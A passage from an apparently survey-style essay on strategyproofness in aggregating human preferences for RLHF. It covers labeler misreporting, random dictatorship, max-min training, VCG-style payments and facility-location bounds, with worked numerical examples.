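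This works only if the training questions match the questions the model faces in use. Suppose labelers judge only one question, a choice between a warm, detailed answer and a cold, brief one, and the trainer credits both features equally. In use, the model chooses on warmth alone nine times out of ten and on detail alone the rest of the time. A labeler who gives warmth a weight of 1 and detail a weight of −2 prefers the cold, brief answer. But voting for it would make the model colder in the nine cases out of ten where this labeler wants warmth, so the labeler does better by voting falsely for the warm, detailed answer. Labelers can gain by lying under the Borda count for the same reason.

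A mismatch between the answers in the preference data and those the reference model tends to produce can reduce welfare even when everyone is honest. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, showed that the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility from RLHF can grow exponentially with how consistently people choose the answer they prefer. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traced this exponential growth to the mismatch. When the two sets of answers match, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards has a worst-case ratio that grows only in proportion to consistency, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. But this guarantee weakens as people become more consistent and vanishes when they always choose the answer they prefer, which is also when pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof.

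### Why other proofs find RLHF manipulable

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that existing RLHF methods reward lying. This result and the one for pooled RLHF can both hold, despite the apparent contradiction, because they concern methods that use different information from the labelers.

| Method | What the answers convey | What the trainer estimates | Does misreporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
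| Pooled RLHF, deterministic answers, matching questions | Which option each labeler prefers | One reward function for everyone | No |
| Pooled RLHF, noisy answers, matching questions | Which option, and how strongly | One reward function for everyone | Yes, by exaggerating |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Which option, and how strongly | A reward function for each group | Yes |
| Pessimistic Social Welfare | Which option, and how strongly | A reward function for each labeler | Yes |

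Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their result for the last two methods, not for pooled RLHF. In both of their two-labeler examples, labeler 1 ranks output b above output a both when honest and when lying. The lie changes only how strong that preference appears. In a vote between the two outputs, each would get one vote whether or not labeler 1 lied.

When answers are noisy, labelers can manipulate pooled RLHF too. They can exaggerate by always picking the option they prefer, which moves the model further in the direction they want. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeler always gains by overstating all their preferences by the same proportion, and that the gain always grows with the overstatement.

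Whether this counts as lying depends on where the noise comes from. If labelers hesitate because they misread or get tired, someone who always picks the better option is only being careful. But the noise also reflects how strongly people feel. In the tables example, suppose nine-tenths of users prefer an answer with a table by 0.1, while the rest prefer one without by 2. Tables get 48% of the pooled votes if everyone answers with the honest amount of noise, but 90% if everyone exaggerates as much as possible. Each labeler gains by exaggerating, no matter what the others do, so strategic labelers push pooled RLHF towards random dictatorship, and the minority loses the influence its strong preference had given it.

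The proof for voting by question also assumes that the trainer knows for certain which option each labeler prefers. If the trainer has to infer this from noisy answers, labelers with weak preferences again have a reason to exaggerate, as they do under the median algorithm.

### Mild majorities and intense minorities

The example with tables also shows that random dictatorship can do worse than a coin toss. The average labeler loses 0.11 from a table, so the best policy never uses one and does 0.055 better than a coin toss. Random dictatorship uses tables 90% of the time and does 0.044 worse than a coin toss. A majority vote would use them every time and do 0.055 worse.

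Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, with at least two features and more than one labeler whose welfare counts, some preferences leave random dictatorship with an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare, whatever probabilities it uses. In their proof, one person has a strong preference about one feature and everyone else has a weaker, opposite preference, so these cancel out in the average. The best policy then depends on a second feature that everyone values slightly, but the policy random dictatorship selects depends almost entirely on the first.

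The guarantee that random dictatorship with equal probabilities achieves at least 1/k of the best welfare for k labelers doesn't apply here, because it requires utilities that are never negative, and a labeler who does worse than a coin toss has negative welfare. If each labeler's less preferred option counts as 0 instead, random dictatorship in the table example achieves an average of 0.101 and the best policy achieves 0.2. The ratio is then 51%, above the guaranteed 10% for ten labelers. Moving the zero point changes this ratio but not the model's behaviour or the loss of 0.099.

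The 1/k upper bound covers every strategyproof method and comes from a single choice among many outputs. The unbounded loss applies only to random dictatorship, and it holds even though each question has only two options.

Labelers who want similar things can lose much less from random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the loss is at most the width of the set of achievable impact vectors times the average distance between a labeler's weights and the population's average weights. The loss in practice therefore depends on how much people disagree.

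### Four sets of real preferences

To find out, Wojtowicz and colleagues used existing records of people choosing between two options:

- In the kidney data, respondents chose which of two patients should receive a transplant. Five features described each patient, including years spent waiting and expected years of life gained. Each respondent answered about 400 questions.
- In the food data, 19 people involved with a charity called 412 Food Rescue each made 45 choices about where to send donated food. The seven features included distance, poverty and the time since the last donation.
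- In the trolley data, from a project called Moral Machine, people chose which of two groups should survive an accident. The 20 features counted different kinds of character, such as girls, doctors and dogs. The analysis kept people who had answered between 100 and 500 questions.
- In the language-model data, called Community Alignment, people from five countries compared responses. The analysis kept 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 comparisons, and used a text-processing model to describe the responses by 15 features.

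The researchers fitted weights to each person's choices and treated them as that person's true preferences. They assumed that a system would face the recorded questions, and compared random dictatorship with equal probabilities to the policy with the highest average welfare. The majority margin below is the gap between the two sides' shares of the vote, so an 80–20 split has a margin of 0.6. The last column comes from a separate check of how well the weights predicted choices left out of the fitting.

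| Data | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average majority margin | Accuracy on unseen choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The loss rises as the majority margin falls. On a question that splits people 80–20, random dictatorship follows the majority 80% of the time, which is 60% of the way from a coin toss to certainty. If the majority's choice is also best for average welfare, the rule achieves 60% of the possible gain on that question. In all four cases, the share of the possible gain achieved across all questions was higher than the average margin. For kidneys, the share was 84% and the average margin was 0.66. Closely contested questions tend to matter less for average welfare, because one side's gains cancel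 the other's losses.

Wojtowicz and colleagues explain the limited losses partly by the type of disagreement. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on whether each feature was good or bad but differed over how much it mattered. In the other two datasets, they often disagreed about both. This doesn't explain how the datasets rank by loss, because the loss was larger in the food data than in the language-model data. People who agree that both poverty and short distances should count can still vote differently when one recipient is poorer and the other is closer. The majority margin captures this kind of disagreement and fits the ranking better.

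The trolley figure is the least reliable. The fitted weights predict only 60% of unseen choices, when guessing would get 50%, so they contain a lot of error. Random errors can look like disagreement between people, which may have inflated the loss. The assumption of linear utility seems to matter less. When the researchers added squared features, predictions clearly improved only for kidneys. They also calculated that if people's utilities really included those squared terms, the averaging policy would lose at most 4% in any dataset by ignoring them.

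These results show how much welfare the rule loses when preferences are like those in the data, but not whether anyone would have lied under another rule. They also leave out majority voting on each question, which is just as strategyproof and loses no welfare wherever the majority's choice maximises the average. Majority voting might have done considerably better than random dictatorship on these datasets, though the minorities that random dictatorship protects would have fared worse.

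### A minimum for each person

In the language-model data, random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and the averaging policy each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore also consider welfare floors, where the trainer maximises average welfare while guaranteeing each labeler a minimum, such as the welfare that person would get from a coin toss. Setting all the floors at the highest level that everyone can reach together gives max-min training.

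The solution maximises a weighted sum in which labeler n has an effective weight of w_n + η_n, where w_n is the labeler's ordinary weight and η_n is an extra weight that is positive only for labelers who would otherwise fall below their floor. In the language-model data, the floors worked as intended, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of this loss came from the few labelers who needed the extra weight.

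The extra weights depend on what people report, so the strategyproofness proof for voting question by question does not cover floors. With floors, a labeler can gain by lying, as a small example shows. Suppose ten labelers have ordinary weights of 0.1 each, and the model faces two questions equally often, one about warmth and one about tables. Nine labelers gain 1 from a warm answer and 1 from a table. The tenth also gains 1 from a warm answer but loses 1 from a table. The floor is the welfare from a coin toss.

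| | Tenth labeler honest | Tenth labeler claims not to care about warmth |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model is warm | 100% | 100% |
| How often it uses tables | 100% | 50% |
| Tenth labeler's true welfare | 0 | 0.25 |
| Each other labeler's welfare | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tenth labeler's effective weight | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With honest reports, the tenth labeler's gain from warmth exactly offsets the loss from tables, so the trainer can meet the floor without giving that labeler extra weight. If the tenth labeler hides the gain, they appear to need protection and receive as much weight as the other nine combined. This is another case of feigned dissatisfaction, and it works even though the trainer is mainly maximising the average.

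Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest, as one possible floor, the welfare each person would get from random dictatorship. If everyone is honest, nobody does worse than under that rule, and average welfare is at least as high. But labelers' reports now determine both the floors and the extra weights, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be their best strategy.

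## Paying or reweighting people to keep them truthful

Welfare floors and max-min training give extra weight to anyone who appears badly off, and people can claim that weight for free. Economists usually prefer to let people claim as much influence as they like but charge them for it, rather than ignore how strongly people feel, as random dictatorship and majority voting do. At the right price, only groups that really care will pay.

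### The fine-tuning game

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, imagine a company that trains one language model for several groups of customers, such as the departments of a firm or the hospitals in a city. Group i has w_i members who share the same tastes. It reports a reward function and its number of members, and it can lie about both. Rewards are never negative, and the company scales them so that each group's favourite output is worth 1. (In another version, each group's rewards add up to 1.) The company then chooses the policy π that maximises

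Σ w_i J_i(π) − D(π, π₀)

Here J_i(π) is the utility of one member of group i, and D is a penalty, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for moving away from the initial model π₀. The formula is an averaging objective, except that the weights now depend on the sizes the groups report.

If the model is free, a group can gain by claiming extra members or by understating the reward of its least-liked output. Understating that reward makes training move probability from that output to others the group likes at least as much. Sun and colleagues prove that this always benefits the group, whatever the other groups report, as long as the group isn't indifferent between all outputs and its true reward for the least-liked one is above 0. If that reward is already 0, the group can't lower it, but misreporting the reward of an output between its least and most liked will usually work.

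### Charging for the harm to others

The remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. The company first trains the model on everyone's reports. For each group, it then works out which model it would have trained without that group, and how much better off the others would have been. The group pays that difference. When calculating how well off the others are, the company subtracts the training penalty, because the penalty is part of what it is trying to minimise.

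Suppose two groups have two members each, and the initial model gives formal answers half the time. Each member of group 1 values a formal answer at 1 and a casual one at 0.5, and each member of group 2 has the reverse values. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with no multiplier.

| | Group 1 honest | Group 1 claims casual answers are worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model is formal | 50% | 73% |
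| Group 1's true utility, both members | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Group 2's utility, both members | 1.50 | 1.27 |
| Training penalty | 0 | 0.11 |
| Group 1's charge | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Group 1's utility after the charge | **1.38** | 1.27 |

Without group 1, the model would be formal 27% of the time, and group 2's utility minus the penalty would be 1.62. If group 1 reports honestly, that figure falls to 1.50, and group 1 pays the difference of 0.12. If it lies, the figure falls to 1.16 and it pays 0.46. Lying gets group 1 0.23 more from the model but makes it pay 0.34 more, so it loses overall. Claiming four members instead of two would produce the same policy and the same charge, because a group's report affects its charge only through the policy.

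The general proof is short. After the charge, group i has

[w_i J_i(π) + the others' reported utility − D(π, π₀)] − [the most the others could have had without i]

Group i's report cannot change the second bracket. The first bracket is the company's own objective, calculated with group i's true preferences. If the group reports honestly, the company maximises that objective, so the group cannot gain by lying. Sun and colleagues also show that an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. For common penalties, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, any other payment scheme that keeps groups truthful can differ from this one only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report.

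This protects the company against a single liar but not against groups that conspire. Suppose groups 1 and 3 have two members each and like formal answers, while group 2 has six members who like casual ones, with the same rewards as before. If all the groups report honestly, the model is formal 27% of the time. If groups 1 and 3 each claim twenty members, the model is almost always formal, and each pays only about 0.001, because the other's false claim would have produced nearly the same model. Each conspiring group's utility rises from 1.27 to 2.00, while group 2's falls from 5.19 to 3.00. If group 1 lied alone, it would pay 2.12, more than the model is worth to it. The company can limit such schemes if it knows roughly how large the groups are.

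Errors in the reward functions can also let a group gain by lying. If the company's version of each reward is off by at most ε, a group can gain at most 2w_iε. For a group of 100 people and an error of 0.05, this limit is 10 units, or a tenth of the most the group could get from any model.

Calculating the charges takes a lot of compute, since the company needs an extra training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company could use checkpoints saved during the main run, which takes almost no extra compute but weakens the guarantee, because a group's report affects the checkpoints. Or it could stop the extra runs early. Honesty then remains the best strategy, but some charges may be negative, so the company would have to pay those groups.

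### What the experiments measured

Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, in two games. In the first, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In the second, one group wanted summaries of Reddit posts to be faithful and the other wanted them to be high quality. The researchers trained a separate model for each reward function, blended these models in different proportions, and used the objective to choose among the blends.

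The researchers tested two lies. A group could report a multiple of its true size, or it could submit a polarised reward function, which subtracts some of the rival's reward from its own and so makes anything the rival likes look worse. Both lies could get the group a model it preferred. Once the researchers subtracted the charges, honest reporting was best in every case.

Further simulations had three groups, which valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The table gives some of the results for the first group, with all rewards scaled from 0 to 1.

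| Group sizes | First group's report | Its utility before the charge | Its utility after the charge | Total utility of all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Honest | 2.66 | **0.57** | 3.08 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Size multiplied by 1.5 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Honest | 1.05 | **0.43** | 6.94 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Size multiplied by 3 | 4.00 | −2.51 | 4.00 |
| 3, 1, 4 | Honest | 0.79 | **0.79** | 5.37 |
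| 3, 1, 4 | Strongly polarised | 3.00 | −1.58 | 3.00 |

The proof already guarantees that honesty gives the best result after the charge, so the losses without a charge are more informative. In the second example, a group with a third of the members could take over the model completely, reducing total utility by 42%. In the third, a mildly polarised report changed nothing because the company was choosing from a limited number of blends, and the lie was too small to change its choice. No people took part, so the experiments do not show whether real customers would think of these lies or understand that the charges make lying pointless.

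### With payments, only weighted sums

Payments work for Sun and colleagues' objective because it is a sum. The economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that this is close to a necessity. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, give the exact statement. It covers rules that choose one of at least three outcomes without using chance, where people can value each outcome at any number and every outcome wins for some set of reports. If any system of payments makes such a rule truthful, there must be fixed weights λ_i and constants κ(a) such that the rule always selects the outcome a with the highest

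Σ λ_i u_i(a) − κ(a)

where u_i(a) is person i's value for the outcome. The weights cannot be negative, and at least one must be positive. Economists call these rules affine maximisers. The theorem is the counterpart of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's for a world with money. Dictatorship is still allowed, as the case where one person has all the weight, but so is any other fixed weighting. The constants can represent a training penalty, since it depends only on the policy.

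Max-min training is not an affine maximiser, because its effective weights change with the reports. The same is true of any robust objective whose weight set contains more than one weighting. If Roberts' theorem applied to these objectives, no system of payments could make people report truthfully under them.

Roberts' theorem does not quite apply, because trainers limit the rewards that people can report. Mishra and Sen repeat an example with two people, three outcomes and values between 0 and 1, in which payments make a rule truthful even though it is not an affine maximiser. But that rule favours some outcomes over others. They prove that a truthful rule that treats all outcomes alike must maximise a weighted sum, even when values have upper and lower limits. Max-min and the other robust objectives treat all outputs alike but do not maximise a weighted sum, so payments cannot make them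 truthful even when reports are limited in this way.

Three features of training still fall outside both theorems. The proofs require rewards to vary independently, which they cannot do once everyone's best output is scaled to exactly 1. A penalty favours outputs that the initial model already tends to produce, so the rule no longer treats outputs alike. A policy that mixes outputs can produce infinitely many outcomes, and a labeler's values for all of them follow from the labeler's values for a few outputs.

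### Why payments fail for max-min

Some of these cases can be calculated directly. In the earlier max-min example with two rival groups, the group that liked formal answers reported valuing them at 0.5 instead of 1, which raised the policy's share of formal answers from half to two-thirds.

To deter this lie, the company would have to charge more for a report of 0.5 than for a report of 1. The lie makes the model answer formally an extra sixth of the time, which is worth 1/6 to a group that truly values formal answers at 1, so the extra charge must be at least 1/6. But a group that truly values them at 0.5 gains only 1/12 from the same change, so it will claim to value them at 1 if the extra charge exceeds 1/12. No charge can therefore keep both groups truthful.

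Max-min gives more influence to people who have less at stake, but a price can only give more influence to those with more at stake. Max-min therefore violates the simplest case of cycle monotonicity, which Sun and colleagues describe as the general test of whether payments can make a training rule truthful. They note that their own payments do not extend to MaxMin-RLHF.

Scaling rewards so that each group's favourite output is worth 1 can reverse the result when there are only two outputs. Suppose the first group prefers formal answers and its rival reports 0 for them. If the first group reports 0 for casual answers, the max-min policy is formal half the time. If it reports 0.5, the policy is formal a third of the time. The group with more at stake therefore gets more of what it wants, and charging between 1/12 and 1/6 more for a report of 0 than for a report of 0.5 keeps both kinds of group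 truthful.

Scaling does not make max-min compatible with payments in general, because it can fail when there are three outputs. Suppose one group's rewards for outputs A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 1, and a second group's are 0.9, 1 and 0. The max-min policy produces A and B half the time each. If the first group reports 0.95 for A, the policy produces A two-thirds of the time. To deter this lie, the extra charge for reporting 0.95 instead of 1 must be at least 1/60. But if the group's true reward for A were 0.95, it would report honestly only if the extra charge were at most 1/120, so no charge works in both cases.

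Earlier work on other problems reached similar conclusions. In *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness*, Mu'alem and Schapira (2015) report a proof by Bikhchandani and colleagues that no payments can make max-min truthful, even in a very restricted kind of auction. Mu'alem and Schapira then ask how closely a truthful mechanism can approximate such goals. In their main example, there are n machines, and only each machine's owner knows how long it would take to do each task. The designer can pay the owners and wants the busiest machine to finish as early as possible, which is a way of protecting the worst-off.

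No truthful mechanism for assigning tasks to n machines, even a randomised one, can guarantee a finishing time below 2 − 1/n times the best possible. With two machines, that is 1.5 times, and the best mechanism Mu'alem and Schapira knew of achieved about 1.59. If the designer instead wanted to minimise total working time, payments would let a truthful mechanism choose the best assignment. The figures don't carry over to language models, because each task goes to one machine while all labelers share a policy. They do confirm that payments remove the welfare loss from truthfulness when the goal is average welfare, but not when it is the welfare of the worst-off.

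### A family of rules that payments can make truthful

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, seem to prove a more optimistic result. Their labelers report a probability for each answer instead of choosing one, and the trainer pools the reports with a rule that depends on a number α. When α is 1, the rule is the ordinary average. As α becomes more negative, the rule approaches taking the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

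Labelers can manipulate this minimum rule. Suppose one labeler truthfully gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.6, while everyone else gives it 0.2. The lowest probabilities are 0.2 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. If the first labeler instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the pooled result is 0.6 and 0.4, matching their true opinion.

Park and colleagues assume that labelers want the pooled result to be close to their own opinion, and they charge each labeler for moving it away from the other labelers' opinions. They prove that, for every finite α, some distance measure makes truthful reporting each labeler's best strategy under these charges. The result covers pooling rules very close to the minimum.

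The result is consistent with Roberts' theorem because it assumes a narrower range of preferences. For each α, the proof measures labelers' dissatisfaction by the distance whose total over all labelers the pooling rule minimises. Under that measure the rule is an averaging objective, so the usual payments work. But the designer chooses α to set how much to protect minorities, and that choice does not change how labelers feel about a given outcome. If their dissatisfaction follows a different measure, the payments are wrong and honesty may no longer be best.

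### Rewarding accuracy instead of charging for influence

A platform that cannot charge people may still be able to offer them influence. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study an app that asks its users about traffic or radio signals and uses their answers to keep updating a language model. They consider paying users for each answer too costly. Instead, each user has a weight that determines how much their reports count, and users want as much weight as possible over time.

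In each round, users report how likely they think it is that, say, a certain road is congested. The app trains on the weighted average of their reports. Later it learns the truth, for example from sensors in the road, and updates each user's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × squared error)

Here α is a small step size, unrelated to Park and colleagues' α, and the squared error is averaged over the round's questions. Someone who believes there is a 60% chance of congestion expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 60% and 0.40 if they report 100%. Honest reports minimise the expected error, so they preserve the most weight.

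The incentive to be truthful depends on the exact formula. A standard method called Hedge multiplies a user's weight by e^(−c × squared error), where c is a constant. This makes gambling attractive, because a good round helps more than a bad round hurts. With c = 1, the same user does best by reporting about 68%.

Hao and Duan judge the app by its regret, the total squared error of its pooled reports minus that of the user who turns out to be most accurate. With N users and T rounds, the reweighting method's regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). This bound grows with the square root of T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the app uses the median instead, its regret can grow in proportion to T. Suppose one of three users is always right and the other two always report 50%. The median is then always 50%, with a squared error of 0.25 per round. After 10,000 rounds its regret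 is 2,500, while the reweighting method's is at most about 222. In a simulation of the reweighting method with five users of differing accuracy, the most accurate one held over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds.

The method also tolerates some errors in the check. If the app's record of the truth is wrong with probability at most ε, a user's best report differs from their true belief by at most ε. But the method requires a fact to check reports against, and no sensor can establish how formal an assistant should be, or whether it should mention the Pell Grant to college applicants.

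A platform could use the majority's view in place of the truth, but that would bring back the incentive to lie. Hao and Duan prove this for a common method that infers both the right answers and each user's reliability from the reports alone. Users can look reliable by agreeing with the majority. On a question of values, people with minority tastes would have to hide them or lose influence. Even if nobody lied, giving one person 90% of the weight makes sense for traffic reports but not for a disagreement about values.

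The proof also assumes that users care only about their weight. Someone who wants less traffic on their own street might falsely report a jam there even though doing so reduces their weight. The lower weight would gradually limit the damage, but the method would not make honesty their best strategy.

### Who would pay

Payments fit best where the people reporting preferences are already customers. The hospitals in Sun and colleagues' example have budgets and must divide the cost of training anyway. They will also use the model, so they can judge what it is worth to them.

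Companies pay most labelers, who may never use the model themselves. Park and colleagues suggest that a company could adjust labelers' pay according to their reports, or that a government that required everyone to share a single model could impose the charges as a tax. They do not test either idea. A labeler who does not care how the model behaves has no reason to manipulate it, and one who does care might quit rather than accept a pay deduction for unusual tastes.

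Charges can also fall on the people whom a designer most wants to protect. Among ten users from the earlier example about tables, nine would each gain 0.2 if the assistant always used tables instead of never, and the one with a screen reader would lose 4. An assistant trained to maximize the average therefore never uses them. Because the screen-reader user's report decides this outcome, that user is charged 1.8 for an accessible format, which equals the others' combined loss, while the other nine pay nothing.

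Differences in wealth make this worse, because the company sees only what people are willing to pay. If each of the nine would pay $2 for tables, the screen-reader user has to outbid $18. A user willing to pay $40 gets an assistant without tables and is charged $18, while one who suffers just as much but can afford only $15 gets the tables. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) proves a version of Roberts' theorem for some cases in which people's utility is not simply value minus payment. In these cases, if taking part never leaves anyone worse off and the company never pays anyone, the only rules that payments can make truthful are those that maximise a weighted sum of willingness to pay, plus constants. Such rules cannot take account of suffering beyond what people can afford to pay to prevent.

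The company can change who bears the cost without weakening the incentive to report truthfully, since it may give or charge each person any amount that their own report does not affect. For example, it could give the screen-reader user 1.8 whatever that user reports. Opposing tables would then cost the user nothing overall, and the user would in effect be turning down 1.8 to put up with them. The company would have to fund this another way, perhaps through a flat subscription fee. It could also give screen-reader users a larger fixed weight. Doubling the weight would halve the charge to 0.9 and make it easier for a poorer user to prevail. For either remedy, the company must use something other than people's reports to identify who needs protection, because everyone would like a larger weight or a payment of 1.8.

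## Whether allowing for uncertain weights makes manipulation easier or harder

A designer who wants to give screen-reader users a larger fixed weight has to decide how much larger. If the designer can't decide, they could list every weighting that seems reasonable and train for the least favourable one, which is the robust objective. Whether this makes the model easier to manipulate depends on what one measures: whether anyone can gain by lying, how much a single report can change the outcome, or how much welfare the designer gives up by insisting on a strategyproof rule.

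Lying can benefit the liar under averaging, under max-min and under most weight sets in between, so checking whether any lie helps does little to distinguish the objectives. Influence and welfare loss are more informative, but they can rank the objectives differently.

### How far one report can move a score

An option's robust score is the lowest weighted sum of reported utilities that any weighting in the weight set gives it. Suppose labeler i changes the utility they report for one option. Under each weighting, that option's sum changes by i's weight times the change in the report. No sum can therefore move further than the largest weight the set allows i times that change, so the lowest sum can't either:

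change in robust score ≤ largest weight allowed for i × change in i's reported utility

With a thousand labelers, the largest weight any one labeler can have is 0.001 under equal weights, 0.02 if the objective averages the 50 worst-off, and 1 under max-min. Allowing more weightings can raise this maximum but never lower it.

Suppose ten labelers are rating two outputs, a and b. Labeler 1 values a at 0.6 and b at 0.8, while each of the other nine values a at 0.7 and b at 0.5. Labeler 1 lies by reporting 0 for a and 1 for b. The table shows each output's score when the objective averages the utilities of the few worst-off labelers.

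| Number of worst-off averaged | a, honest | b, honest | a, after the lie | b, after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (max-min) | **0.600** | 0.500 | 0 | **0.500** |
| 2 | **0.650** | 0.500 | 0.350 | **0.500** |
| 3 | **0.667** | 0.500 | 0.467 | **0.500** |
| 4 | **0.675** | 0.500 | **0.525** | 0.500 |
| 10 (equal weights) | **0.690** | 0.530 | **0.630** | 0.550 |

The lie changes the choice when the objective averages the 1, 2 or 3 worst-off labelers, but not when it averages 4 or more. When the lie works, labeler 1 gains 0.2 and everyone else loses 0.2.

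The fall in a's score equals the limit in every row. With three labelers averaged, for example, it is 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.2. Raising the report for b had an effect only under equal weights, because labeler 1 is the best-off person at b and the least favourable weighting gives them no weight.

Allowing the policy to mix outputs makes this lie less effective but lets it work under more objectives. With honest reports, the model would produce b at most 25% of the time under any of these objectives. After the lie, it produces b 58% of the time if the objective averages over the worst-off one to five labelers. This is because labeler 1 now claims to gain 1 from b, which outweighs a loss of 0.2 for each of up to four others. With six labelers in the average, the claimed gain equals the total loss, and with seven or more the lie fails.

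### Overstating and understating

The rival groups from the earlier max-min example show how the width of the weight set affects different lies. One group values formal answers at 1 and casual ones at 0, and the other does the reverse. The designer allows either group any weight up to a cap c, which lies between 0.5 and 1. If both groups report honestly, the model answers formally half the time, assuming the trainer splits ties evenly when c is 0.5.

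Now suppose the formal group reports a value of s for formal answers. The best policy is always one of three:

- Always casual, with a robust score of 1 − c.
- Always formal, with a score of (1 − c)s.
- Formal with probability 1/(1 + s), which equalises the groups' reported utilities and has a score of s/(1 + s).

The trainer selects whichever policy scores highest. Understating helps the formal group as long as the balanced policy still wins, which requires s to exceed (1 − c)/c. Overstating helps only if it makes the always-formal policy win, which requires s to exceed c/(1 − c).

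| Cap on a group's weight | Most formal answers the group can get by understating | Report that makes every answer formal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (equal weights) | No gain | Above 1 |
| 0.6 | Just under 60% | Above 1.5 |
| 0.75 | Just under 75% | Above 3 |
| 0.9 | Just under 90% | Above 9 |
| 1 (max-min) | Almost 100% | No report is high enough |

Widening the set of permitted weights lets a group gain more by understating its utility and makes it harder to gain by overstating it. The least favourable weighting gives the largest permitted weight to groups that look badly off, as a group does when it understates its utility, and the smallest to those that look well off.

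Which effect matters more depends on the range of possible reports. If nobody can report more than the true value of 1, overstating is impossible, and widening the set only increases what the formal group can gain. If reports can go up to 2, the group can make every answer formal by overstating when the cap is below two-thirds, and can get a share of formal answers just below the cap by understating when it is above two-thirds. The group gains least when the cap is just above two-thirds, where it can't get more than about 67% of the answers by lying. Under either equal weights or max-min, it could get all or nearly all of them.

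In this example, some uncertainty about the weights makes manipulation harder, but too much makes it easier. A real designer would struggle to find the best cap because it depends on how far people can exaggerate relative to utilities the designer doesn't know.

### What truthfulness costs

A designer can avoid both kinds of lie by using a strategyproof rule, but that rule may perform poorly on the robust objective. The clearest results on this tradeoff come from facility location, where a planner chooses one point, such as a site for a library, and each person's loss is their distance from it. The same model applies to choosing how cautious an assistant should be.

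Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye (2014), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location*, measured total dissatisfaction by the L_p norm. If person i is at distance d_i, this is

(Σ d_i^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the norm is the sum of the distances. As p rises, longer distances count for more, and at p = ∞ only the longest counts.

The L_p norm is closely related to the robust objective. Dividing it by n^(1/p), where n is the number of people, gives a normalised cost without changing which location is best. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about weighted sums, then implies that

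normalised cost = maximum over w in W_p of Σ w_i d_i

The maximum appears here because these are costs, so the least favourable weighting is the one that makes the total highest. The set W_p contains all non-negative weightings for which the average of (n × w_i)^q is at most 1, with q = p/(p − 1). At p = 1, this means that no weight may exceed 1/n, so the least favourable choice is equal weights. At p = ∞, the weights need only add up to at most one, and they all fall on the person furthest away. The set widens steadily in between, and the largest weight one person can have is n^(−1/p). (Unlike the weight sets described earlier, W_p also includes weightings that add up to less than one.)

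The best location is manipulable for every p above 1, including the earlier examples of p = 2 (the average) and p = ∞ (the midpoint of the extremes). The median is strategyproof, and Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that the p-norm of people's distances from it is at most 2^(1−1/p) times the minimum. The bound follows from pairing the leftmost person with the rightmost, the second from the left with the second from the right, and so on. The median lies between the two members of every pair. If they are a distance L apart, their distances from the median, each raised to the power p, add up to at most L^p. For any other location, this sum is at least 2(L/2)^p, so the sum for the median is at most 2^(p−1) times as large. Adding over all pairs and taking the p-th root gives the ratio.

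No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a better ratio. With two people at 0 and 1, a rule that did better would have to choose a point y strictly between them. If the second person were at y instead, the rule would have to choose a point strictly between 0 and y. That person could then claim to be at 1 and get y.

On a line, then, requiring truthfulness doesn't raise the cost under the plain sum but can double it under max-min. This measure can look alarming even when one person has little influence. Suppose a thousand people have ideal points between 0 and 10 and the designer sets p to 2, so the best location is their average. A single liar can move it by at most 0.01. The strategyproof alternative can still raise the cost by 41%, and adding more people doesn't reduce that figure, because the worst case has half of them at one point and half at another.

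The comparison also assumes that a designer who doesn't insist on truthfulness will get honest reports anyway. Suppose 60 people want a caution level of 4 and 40 want 6. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 4.8. If the 60 report 0 and the 40 report 10, the average is 4, which is also the median of the honest reports.

### Two dimensions

Moving from averaging to max-min adds less to the loss from requiring truthfulness when there are two features. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under L_p-norm Social Cost* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2026) studies locations in a plane with straight-line distances. It analyzes the rule that takes the median of each coordinate, which earlier work had shown to be the best deterministic strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike. The paper proves that this rule's worst-case ratio to the optimal social cost is √2, about 1.41,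 for every p from 1 to 2, and 2^(1−1/p) for larger p. Requiring truthfulness can therefore raise the social cost by 41% even under the plain sum, and widening the weight set does not increase this figure until p exceeds 2.

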